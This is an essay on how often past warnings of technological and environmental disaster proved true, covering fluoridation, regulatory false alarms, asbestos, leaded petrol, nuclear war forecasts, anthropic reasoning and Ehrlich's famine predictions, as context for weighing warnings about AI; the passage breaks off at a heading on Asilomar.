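Mazur (2001), in *Looking Back at Fluoridation*, shows how he judged one case. American cities began adding fluoride to drinking water in 1945 to prevent tooth decay, and opponents warned that it would cause cancer, among other things. Much of the literature was written to promote or discredit fluoridation, so Mazur relied on a 1993 review by the National Research Council, a scientific body that advises the US government. By then researchers had compared fluoride levels with cancer rates in more than 50 studies, and the reviewers saw no credible evidence of a link. One well-publicised study that did report a link had not properly adjusted for age, and cities with older residents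 have more cancer with or without fluoridation.

The opponents were right that fluoride can stain teeth. Mazur also thinks health officials were reckless to promote fluoridation so early, when they had examined children in one of the test cities after only three or four years of exposure. The opponents' warning was reasonable at the time, but its most frightening part turned out to be unsupported.

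Mazur points out that the campaigners against fluoride and the campaigners against nuclear fallout made virtually the same case. Both said that misguided leaders were exposing whole populations, without their consent, to small doses of something known to be dangerous in large ones. Fallout did cause cancers, so the arguments alone would not have helped anyone tell the false warning about fluoride from a true one. This supports the sceptic's point that a good-sounding argument is weak evidence of danger, but it also means that an argument's resemblance to an old false alarm does little to show that a technology is safe.

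A major strength of the 42 percent figure is that Mazur didn't pick the cases. The summary of his research grant on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan to take an existing collection of warnings and find out which had been valid. Lawless, who did pick the cases, wanted a representative sample but followed no strict criteria. Real hazards may have been easier to remember, since their victims keep appearing in the news after groundless scares have faded. If so, the true share of false alarms was higher. The sample is also so small that, even if the 31 cases had been drawn at random, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 59 percent.

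### Who gave the warning

Mazur's main finding is that the best clue to whether a warning was true was its source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared in isolation rather than when the news was already full of health scares. Neither the amount of coverage nor efforts by journalists or campaigners to generate it predicted whether a warning was true.

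An invented example that fits Mazur's totals shows roughly how much it helps to know whether a warning came from scientists. Suppose scientists issued 15 of the 31 warnings and were right about 12, while everyone else issued 16 and was right about 6. A reader who didn't know the source of a warning would give it a 58 percent chance of being true. Learning that it came from scientists would raise this to 80 percent, and learning that it came from anyone else would lower it to about 38 percent. The likelihood ratio for a scientific source is about 2.9, so knowing the source is useful, but a reader who relied on it could still easily be wrong.

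There are reasons to be careful even with that. Mazur looked for the pattern in the same 31 cases that he used to demonstrate it, so it still needs testing on a fresh set. The judging may also be slightly circular. If Mazur settled the other cases as he settled fluoridation, he relied on panels of scientists from orthodox institutions, who may be kinder to warnings from people like themselves. (This can't explain much in a case like thalidomide, where nobody disputes the injuries.)

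The best-known warning in the collection, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), fits Mazur's clues poorly. Carson, whose book turned the public against DDT, had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist and a citizen. Resources for the Future's reviewer also notes that her readers remembered recent alarms over thalidomide and over weedkiller on cranberries. Anyone applying the clues in 1962 would have given her warning less credence, yet DDT was doing serious harm to wildlife. Warnings about AI come from both scientists and campaigners, so the clue about who gives a warning can't settle them all at once.

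### Four cases out of 88

Critics of regulation have compiled much longer lists of supposed false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) checked 88 of them for the European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies governments with environmental information. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which governments had allegedly regulated a health or environmental risk unnecessarily. Most came from a handful of works, including Mazur's book. They also cite *Global Warming and Other Eco-Myths*, a 2002 collection edited by Ronald Bailey, who later used failed prophecies to argue against pausing AI research.

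Hansen and Tickner call a case a regulatory false positive if regulators acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity didn't pose that risk. Only four cases qualified. The counts below add up the verdicts in their full list.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion, PCBs, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
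| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, Southern corn leaf blight |

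Two of the four cases have little to do with fear of technology. In 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of 107 reported cases of a rare nerve disorder, including six deaths. The epidemic never came. In the other case, a blight destroyed much of the 1970 corn harvest, and the US Department of Agriculture had extra corn planted in 1971 because it expected the disease to return. The blight did return, but it caused much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

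Both of these look more like real risks that didn't materialise than false alarms. Hansen and Tickner themselves say that, even in hindsight, it is not obvious that vaccinating everyone was an overreaction. There had been some reassuring evidence, though. When British researchers gave six volunteers the flu virus, four developed minor symptoms and two developed none.

Saccharin is a much clearer false alarm. American regulators required a warning label in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists later concluded that it doesn't have the same effect in people. Food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, is similar. In 1968 US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after a review of the research found that irradiated food had harmed animals. The regulators approved no further uses until the 1980s, and in 1981 a World Health Organization review found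 the process safe for consumers.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced". Four of their 88 cases, less than 5 percent, were needless warnings. That figure doesn't measure how often warnings in general turn out to be wrong, because the 88 cases are all warnings that critics had called needless. Thalidomide isn't on the list, for example, because nobody complains that governments overreacted to it. If the critics had chosen well, nearly all 88 warnings would have been needless.

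The study's most interesting result is that people who set out to collect groundless scares included 28 real risks, among them the hole in the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Readers who see a list of failed prophecies in an article about AI should check whether each prophecy was actually wrong.

The same study is much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. One of the best-known false alarms of recent decades, the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, began in 1998 with a study of 12 children. Large studies then found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell in the meantime. Hansen and Tickner exclude this case because no government restricted the vaccine. That rule is fair for judging regulators, who behaved sensibly, but anyone judging warnings would have to count the case. Some of the excluded alarms were true, though, such as the one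 about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

Because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless, a scare can remain "undecided" for decades, which also keeps down the number counted as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer in humans. They class the cranberry scare of 1959 as undecided, while Resources for the Future's reviewer calls it a false alarm.

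The share of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. If we compare only the four false positives with the 28 real risks, 12.5 percent of the alarms were false. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false too raises the share to 15 of 43, or 35 percent. If every undecided case also turned out to be harmless, it would be 47 of 75, or 63 percent. These figures exclude the 13 cases in the two mixed categories, which don't fit either side.

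The "real" verdicts are open to dispute too. The study first appeared as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that it labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Cox objected, for example, that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Some entries in the 2013 list make this objection plausible. Monosodium glutamate is listed as a real risk, although it is still a common food additive. Other reviewers reach different verdicts on the same cases. *Health Scares*, a review of research on the subject, lists hormone replacement therapy as a common scare, while Hansen and Tickner call its link with breast cancer a real risk.

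Another problem is that Hansen and Tickner have no category for exaggerated warnings about real risks. They reasonably call acid rain a real risk. A US government research programme reported in 1996 that most forests were not known to be suffering from it, but that some sensitive ones were, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. Anyone who had predicted dying forests across the whole country would still have exaggerated badly.

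Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, and they suggest that some of the mistaken complaints come from companies that manufacture doubt about their products' dangers. They also admit that other researchers might sort the 88 cases somewhat differently. Their figure of four is the number of regulations critics could name that were aimed at a danger science later ruled out with high confidence.

### Warnings that people ignored

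The opposite error is to dismiss a warning that turns out to be true. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains fourteen such histories. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. In 1906 a doctor told an official inquiry about an asbestos worker who said nine of his workmates had died. The agency points out that nobody checked the story, and the doctor took the lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm. Britain decided to ban the last common type of asbestos in 1998. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there, and researchers expected past exposure to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years.

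Leaded petrol followed a similar course, which Needleman and Gee trace in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would linger at street level and seriously threaten public health. When the head of the service asked General Motors about this, its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and was confident that streets would be almost free of lead.

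In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. He forecast both the harm and the delay well. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Europe followed in the 1980s. *ETHYL* (Kovarik 2005) also describes an industry that ignored early warnings and funded scientists willing to support it.

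The case of leaded petrol suggests applying Mazur's clue to reassurances as well as warnings. General Motors stood to profit from calming people down, just as Melville's lightning-rod salesman profits from frightening them. Henderson and Clark were professors with no product to sell, so the clue would have helped the public in this case. It would have been less helpful with asbestos, because Deane was a government official.

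Governments acted faster on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning to 1974, and the United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays three years later, well before most of Europe. So the warnings in this collection were neglected for anywhere from a few years to a century.

These histories don't show how often people ignore true warnings. The agency chose all fourteen because the danger was real, and most of the writers had taken part in the events they describe. Joe Farman, for instance, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the hole in the ozone layer. The agency did ask industry for examples of needless precaution. Some people recommended an American collection of about 25 scares, but after a closer look they declined to put forward even its best half dozen. The agency mentioned the Y2K computer bug as another possible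 example.

Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives" (real dangers that regulators missed). Their evidence can't show this, because they took the candidate false positives from critics and tested them strictly, while the agency picked the false negatives because they had ended badly. A fair comparison would need a single pool of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Lawless's collection comes closest, and Mazur counted only moderately more true warnings than false ones in it.

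Warnings about social change are harder to score than any of these, and many of the ones people now laugh at came true. In 1906 the bandleader John Philip Sousa warned that recorded music would discourage people from learning to play and sing for themselves. Recordings did largely replace amateur music in the home. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memories, and few people today can recite a long poem. These warnings look silly because most of us are happy with what we got in exchange. Sousa and the king were still right about what would happen, so their warnings don't belong on a list of failed predictions, though a sceptic can fairly say that people adapted or that the gains outweighed the losses.

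### The size of the harm

Most of the cases examined by Mazur and by Hansen and Tickner concern extra cancers, poisoned workers or damaged wildlife. The officials who feared a repeat of the 1918 flu, which killed 40 to 50 million people, had a far larger disaster in mind, but even they were not predicting the end of humanity.

These counts are of limited use for judging warnings about AI. Many substances hurt somebody, so it isn't surprising that 58 percent of the warnings Mazur studied were true, but that would be an unreasonable starting probability for a warning of human extinction. Both studies also count a warning as true if there was a real danger, even if it was smaller than claimed. By that standard, a prediction that AI would kill everyone could count as true if AI caused a bad industrial accident.

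A warning's source may be a more reliable guide to extinction warnings than the base rate is, but it wouldn't change their probability much by itself. Suppose that one in a thousand extinction warnings is true. With the likelihood ratio of 2.9 from the earlier example, learning that a warning came from scientists at an orthodox institution would raise its probability to about three in a thousand. Even that assumes scientists can recognise a threat to the whole species as well as they can recognise a poison, and they may have less evidence to go on than Henderson, who could draw on centuries of lead poisoning among painters and potters.

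## Were the warnings of nuclear war wrong?

Nuclear war is on most lists of failed prophecies. It is a closer comparison for AI catastrophe than the pesticides and food additives in Mazur's count, because many who warned about it thought it could end the human race. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But people's predictions, and their confidence in them, varied widely, and some warnings have held up much worse than others.

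### Three dated predictions

In October 1961 Bertrand Russell warned a crowd in Trafalgar Square that anyone still alive a year later would be lucky. In Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963), an interviewer reminded him of this and asked for a new estimate. Russell replied that the world had been extremely lucky so far, and put the odds at "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century. Bailey quotes these odds to argue against AI warnings. The quotation seems accurate, since Russell wrote to the magazine in March 1963 that the interview was fine, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 127997* (2015).

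Russell claimed to be speaking as a mathematician but gave no calculation, and his 75 percent chance of extinction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. He estimated that a nuclear war would kill at least half the population of America and Russia and everyone in Western Europe and Britain, which would leave most of the human race alive. If only half of all possible nuclear wars would have killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 50 percent even if war were certain. He also told Playboy that humanity would "not long survive" without something like a world government built from regional blocs. No such government exists and humanity has survived so far, which counts against his reasoning as well as his odds.

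The Trafalgar Square warning is harder to judge. The Cuban missile crisis came about a year after the speech, and "lucky" may be a fair description of how it ended.

Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, recalls a "distinguished pundit" who in 1960 called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. The description matches C. P. Snow, the British novelist and former physicist, who addressed American scientists that December. Snow argued that if enough countries made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. He was certain this would happen if countries failed to agree on limits. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except underground ones, but the arms race continued and China tested a bomb the next year.

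No nuclear bomb exploded in war or by accident during the ten years Snow's forecast covered. The closest events were two American bomber crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosives inside the hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but did not cause a nuclear explosion. Snow's error is worse than Russell's because Snow was certain, while Russell allowed a one in four chance that he was wrong.

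In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4 by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He saw a possibility that a president in the 1970s would face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers.

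There were five declared nuclear powers in 1970, and probably a sixth, since Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. India tested a device in 1974, and by 2025 the total had reached nine. Kennedy worded his 1963 forecast carefully, but he had made a bolder version in 1960. As a presidential candidate debating Richard Nixon, he insisted that "ten, fifteen, twenty" countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964, a forecast Mueller mentions. The true figure for 1964 was five. By 1963 Kennedy had postponed the date by about a decade, and much the same forecast failed again.

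### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Before the first bomb test, some of the physicists building the bomb worried that it might set fire to the air, but they worked out that it couldn't. Nobody had predicted that it would, so this wasn't a failed prophecy, though people sometimes list it as one.

The worry was that the heat of the blast would make nitrogen nuclei in the air collide hard enough to fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, and so on around the planet. Such a reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Electrons in very hot air give off radiation, and because air is transparent, most of that energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.

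According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered his colleagues a bet on whether the test would burn only New Mexico or the whole world. Hans Bethe had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible. Three Manhattan Project scientists set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains". They had deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure of the physics. Even so, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains in the worst case. That case required a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air.

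Bethe gave the public a simpler argument in 1946, in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. He argued that the material around an exploding bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which is about 20 million degrees. Nuclear reactions must therefore be rarer in that material than in the star, and even a star takes billions of years to use up its fuel.

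The episode did produce one bad estimate. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) discusses an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would give such a figure. He asked Bethe through an intermediary, and Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

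Even if the figure had been right, it would not have been reassuring. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. The physicists also lacked complete proof. As Kent notes, the 1946 report acknowledges that its argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis, and it recommends further work.

This false alarm was unusually harmless because the people who raised it also checked it before anyone had to rely on the answer. It shows that experts can drop a frightening idea when the physics contradicts it. Nobody could do a similar calculation for nuclear war, because it depends on what frightened people decide to do.

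### Does no war mean no risk?

Russell's odds look bad now, and we can calculate how bad. He gave humanity a 25 percent chance of surviving the century. Suppose a sceptic in 1963 gave it 95 percent. Humanity survived, which was 3.8 times as probable on the sceptic's estimate as on Russell's, so a reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now be 79 percent confident in the sceptic.

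Survival is fairly good evidence against Russell's forecast, but it is almost no evidence against someone who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction, and so a 90 percent chance of survival. The sceptic's probability of survival was only 1.06 times as high, so a reader evenly divided between the sceptic and this person should move from 50 percent to about 51 percent in the sceptic's favour. People who cite Russell's failure as a reason to dismiss every estimate of extinction risk treat a 10 percent forecast the same way as Russell's.

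The same reasoning applies to nuclear wars that would not kill everyone. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so hostile powers have faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years. The calculation below shows roughly which yearly chances of war we can rule out after 77 years without one. It assumes the same chance every year, which is unrealistic because crises come in clusters.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | How strongly the peace favours "no risk" over this figure |
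|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% | 1.04 to 1 |
| 0.25% | 82% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 46% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 5% | 2% | 52 to 1 |

Some warnings clearly fail this test. Mueller quotes a scientist who suggested in 1974 that a nuclear explosion would kill a lot of people every four or five years. If such explosions happened once every five years on average, the chance of none in the 52 years since would be about 1 in 33,000.

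Recent estimates are much lower, and so much harder to refute. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear specialists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist gave about 5 percent and the median superforecaster about 1 percent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. In 2008 the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman put the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban one would lead to full-scale war at between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war is about what one would expect on any of these estimates, so that record doesn't show which is right.

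### Near misses

The absence of nuclear war is consistent with either a small risk or no risk, so people look for occasions when war nearly began. Russell told Playboy that the most likely cause of nuclear war was misinterpretation, such as someone mistaking a meteor on a radar screen for an attack and pressing the button. A similar error had already occurred in October 1960, when a new American radar station at Thule detected the Moon rising over Norway and reported a missile attack. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

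The most famous near miss came on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain thought war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of firing it. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

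In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Even if Petrov had believed the warning, his superiors would still have had to believe him and decide to launch.

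Estimating the probability that each of these incidents would end in war, then combining the estimates, can give a suspiciously high total risk. The podcast host Julia Galef raised this problem in a 2021 conversation with the philosopher Toby Ord, which *nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, quotes at length. Galef would have given many near misses about a 25 percent chance of ending in war. At that rate, the chance of peace is 42 percent after three incidents but only 6 percent after ten, which would make the absence of war surprising. Galef took this as a reason to doubt the 25 percent figures. Ord agreed that very large totals suggest a mistake, and added that hardly anyone has written about how to make such estimates when we already know the outcome.

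Galef's doubt is reasonable. In every near miss something worked, either an officer's common sense or a second person whose agreement was needed. If most officers would have distrusted their instruments as Petrov did, the chance of war in each incident was probably a few percent or less. But the incidents make it very hard to believe there was no risk. They also happened in the way Russell said to expect, though his estimate of the likelihood of war was much less accurate.

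### Did the warnings prevent the war?

Kennedy's warning is the strongest candidate for a harm that was averted, because he said in advance what would avert it. The test ban treaty came less than five months after his news conference, and a 1968 treaty committed most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up its weapons research, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

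Mueller doubts that treaties deserve much of the credit. He argues that few countries wanted the bomb, because it is expensive and has almost no military use, and that efforts to stop its spread made it more attractive to some regimes. This lack of interest probably explains much of the gap between Kennedy's numbers and what happened. It doesn't explain South Korea and Taiwan, which both had weapons programmes in the 1970s and gave them up under American pressure.

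Safeguards also changed after people saw what could go wrong. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. During the 1960s the United States began fitting weapons with locks that open only with a code, and in 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for use in a crisis. These measures made the kind of accident Snow predicted less likely, though nobody can point to a particular explosion they prevented.

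Fear may also have helped less directly, by creating a taboo against using nuclear weapons. Mueller accepts that the taboo exists but thinks generals had enough practical reasons not to use them without it. An American study during the Korean War found that troops could rarely identify large masses of enemy soldiers in time to attack them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, General Colin Powell examined the nuclear options and found that seriously damaging even one armoured division spread out in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Mueller also argues that Soviet leaders never had any interest in a major war, so there was little to deter.

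This is a strong case against the fear that one side would deliberately attack the other. However, Russell had called deliberate war the least likely kind, so much of Mueller's evidence doesn't bear on what Russell feared most. Mueller's best answer is that false alarms matter less when neither side expects or wants a war. The officers confused by the Moon, for example, had a political reason to doubt their radar. That answer is less reassuring about October 1962, when both sides thought war might be close.

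It is also suspiciously convenient to say that a warning prevented the disaster, because anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can say so. We can test the claim by asking whether the person named the remedy beforehand and whether people then adopted it. Kennedy meets both conditions, but Snow meets them only partly, because he wanted limits on nuclear arms and got a partial test ban while the arsenals kept growing.

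Russell mostly failed to get the policies he wanted. He wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons and neutral countries to arbitrate between East and West, and neither happened. But he sent Khrushchev a cable during the Cuban crisis, and Playboy describes the reply as the first public sign that Khrushchev meant to avoid rash action. Russell pointed out that 12 Soviet ships turned back within hours. However, Khrushchev had many other reasons to avoid a fight with the American navy.

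Vague warnings are even easier to defend afterwards than Russell's, which at least gave a number that others could check. In the late 1950s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote of a "world of persistent danger" in which preventing general war over the next decade would be "hard at best". Mueller reports that at the end of the Cold War, Wohlstetter acknowledged that the likelihood of such a war had never been very large.

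### Nobody is left to record an extinction

If Russell had been right, nobody would have been alive in 2001 to record it. Any list of extinction forecasts will therefore contain only failures, however dangerous the world has been. Some people conclude that our survival is no evidence of safety. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* rejects this conclusion but states the argument for it bluntly: humanity could have destroyed itself in the 1960s in 99 percent of possible worlds, and you would still have been born in one where it didn't.

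This problem is called an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions needed for someone to observe anything also limit what they can observe. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, applied the idea to cosmic disasters. Life on Earth has lasted nearly 4 billion years, but that may not mean planet-sterilising events are rare. If intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, any intelligent species will look back on a long history without such an event, however common they are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of disasters that leave no observers.

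Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that our survival is evidence that the risk of extinction was low, even though we could never have observed our own extinction. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only long fish, and so learns nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. But if a person who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the size of the holes is evidence that there were no small fish. For Thomas, our existence is evidence in the same way that the size of the holes is.

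His other example fits the Cold War better. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are little or no evidence that the diet is healthy. But if the researcher picks ten young people who eat that way and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence. The people who heard Russell's odds in 1963 are like the young people, because they were already alive when he made the forecast and could wait to see what happened.

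Counting worlds gives the same answer as the earlier calculation. If the sceptic is right in 1,000 worlds and Russell is right in another 1,000, people survive to the end of the century in 950 of the sceptic's worlds and 250 of Russell's. Someone in a surviving world is therefore 3.8 times as likely to be in one of the sceptic's worlds as in one of Russell's.

A critic can object that this assumes what is in dispute, because it treats finding oneself alive as something that might not have happened. If we take it as given that somebody is here to ask the question, survival is certain on every theory and we learn nothing from it. Thomas has the better argument on this central point, at least for a forecast that people heard and could live to see fail.

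Thomas also considers events that only sometimes kill everyone, such as supervolcanic eruptions. A planet with survivors tends to have had fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, so its record understates the risk. But the planet's survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and in his model the two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a fair estimate. The model assumes that we know how likely each eruption is to be fatal. For nuclear crises, that likelihood is the main thing we don't know, and our surviving them all is some evidence that each was less deadly than it seemed.

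Observer selection is an even smaller problem for disasters that leave survivors. As *against anthropic shadow* explains, the supposed bias grows as the chance of surviving the catastrophe falls. In Russell's minimum estimate of a nuclear war, plenty of people in Asia, Africa and Latin America would have survived to record it. Suppose that war and peace had been equally likely, and that a war would have left half as many people alive today. Across both possible outcomes, a third of the people looking back would have a nuclear war in their past.

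One participant in *nuclear war anthropics* guesses that a war killing a billion people would leave a tenth as many people interested in this sort of question, which would reduce the share from a third to one in eleven. Another compares a family in Washington, who would probably have died in a war, with a family in New Zealand, who would probably have lived. On this view, the long peace is better evidence of safety for the New Zealand family than for the Washington family. Thomas's argument implies that both families should draw the same conclusion.

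None of this excuses Snow's or Kennedy's forecast. If a few bombs had gone off by accident, nearly everyone would have survived to see that Snow was right, and if there had been 25 nuclear powers, people could have counted them.

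## Were the famine, biotechnology and Y2K disasters prevented, or never coming?

Kennedy proposed a remedy for the spread of nuclear weapons, and governments adopted it. This shows that they listened to him, but not that the weapons would have spread further without the remedy, because people can also be persuaded to guard against a danger that doesn't exist.

A claim that a repair averted harm is convincing if someone can explain step by step how the harm would have happened, the repair blocked one of those steps, and a comparison group faced the same danger without the repair. If that group was harmed, the repair probably mattered. If it was fine, either the danger was small or something else protected the group. Hansen and Tickner wanted high confidence before they would call a warning false, and it seems fair to be about as strict with people who say their warning prevented a disaster.

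### Famine

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, despite any crash programmes governments might begin. Later editions changed the period to the 1970s and 1980s.

Famines killed perhaps three or four million people in the 1970s. The worst were in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and in Bangladesh in 1974. Even these had causes other than too many people and too little food. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per head in 1974 than in the years on either side, but floods had cost farm labourers their wages just as the price of rice rose sharply. If Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, his forecast was at least fifty times too high.

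Ehrlich was right about population growth, which took the world from about 3.5 billion people in 1968 to 4.4 billion in 1980, but he was wrong about crops. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, had developed wheat with short, stiff stems that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, so farmers could give it far more fertiliser. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile assessment of Ehrlich's career, points out that this was under way when he wrote, so his warning "was already out of date when it was made".

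According to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, optimists were already citing the "Green Revolution" of new crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation, but Ehrlich was not persuaded. Thomas Malthus made a similar mistake in 1798, when he argued that population would always outrun food. National Geographic's *Cheap Food* credits the industrial revolution and the ploughing of common land with the growth in England's food supply that made Malthus look wrong. Both men underestimated technology. People who fear rapid progress in AI are unlikely to repeat that mistake, though they could still underestimate the technologies that might protect us.

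The new crops certainly prevented a lot of hunger. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that, without them, people in developing countries would have been eating 13 to 14 percent fewer calories by 2000. That would have been a terrible loss for people who were already poor, but far less severe than the hundreds of millions of deaths Ehrlich predicted by 1979. The world also had food to spare in the 1960s. The United States was paying farmers to leave land idle, and American grain shipments had carried India through two failed monsoons in 1965 and 1966.

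Sub-Saharan Africa provides a rough comparison group, because the Green Revolution largely passed it by. The 200 million deaths Ehrlich described would have been about 5 percent of the world's population, and the same share of sub-Saharan Africa was around 15 million people. Drought and famine in Ethiopia and the Sahel killed some hundreds of thousands in the 1970s. Africa was less crowded than India, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that a famine of the scale Ehrlich described was not coming in that decade even without the new wheat.

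Ehrlich later claimed some credit for the outcome, telling VOA, the American international broadcaster, in 2006 that measures adopted when "me and others" raised the issue had reduced the number of large famines. The others who warned of famine have a decent claim, because fear of famine was one reason American foundations paid for crop research in the 1940s, 1950s and early 1960s. Ehrlich's claim is weak, since he published after most of that work and had said that crash programmes could not succeed.

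He also preferred a different remedy, much stronger population control than the voluntary family planning most campaigners favoured. India's government tried something similar in 1976 and 1977, when it sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure. Whatever effect this had on later births, it can't explain why people had enough to eat in the early 1970s.

Ehrlich's other defence was that the famine had happened. In a mid-2000s letter to a newspaper, quoted in Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism*, he said that "conservatively 200 million people have starved to death" since 1968. The magazine accepted the figure but replied that it was much better than he had predicted. That is five to six million deaths a year, whereas he had forecast at least 20 million. Ehrlich gave VOA a higher figure of 10 to 15 million a year and called it a "dispersed famine".

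Schade and Pimentel (2009), in *Population crash*, go further and describe a "perpetual famine" in which half the world's people suffer some form of malnourishment, including a shortage of protein or vitamins and minerals. These problems are real and deadly, but they were at least as bad when Ehrlich wrote, so under a definition this wide his forecast would already have been true when he made it. But he predicted that the world's death rate would rise, and it fell.

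Ehrlich might still turn out to have been early, but his later forecasts can't make the original one correct. In 2008 he was predicting an "increase in the death rate". Ehrlich and Harte (2015) made a new forecast with a new date, arguing that the world needed profound changes to avoid an unprecedented famine while its population grew by a further 30 percent by 2050.

### Asilomar

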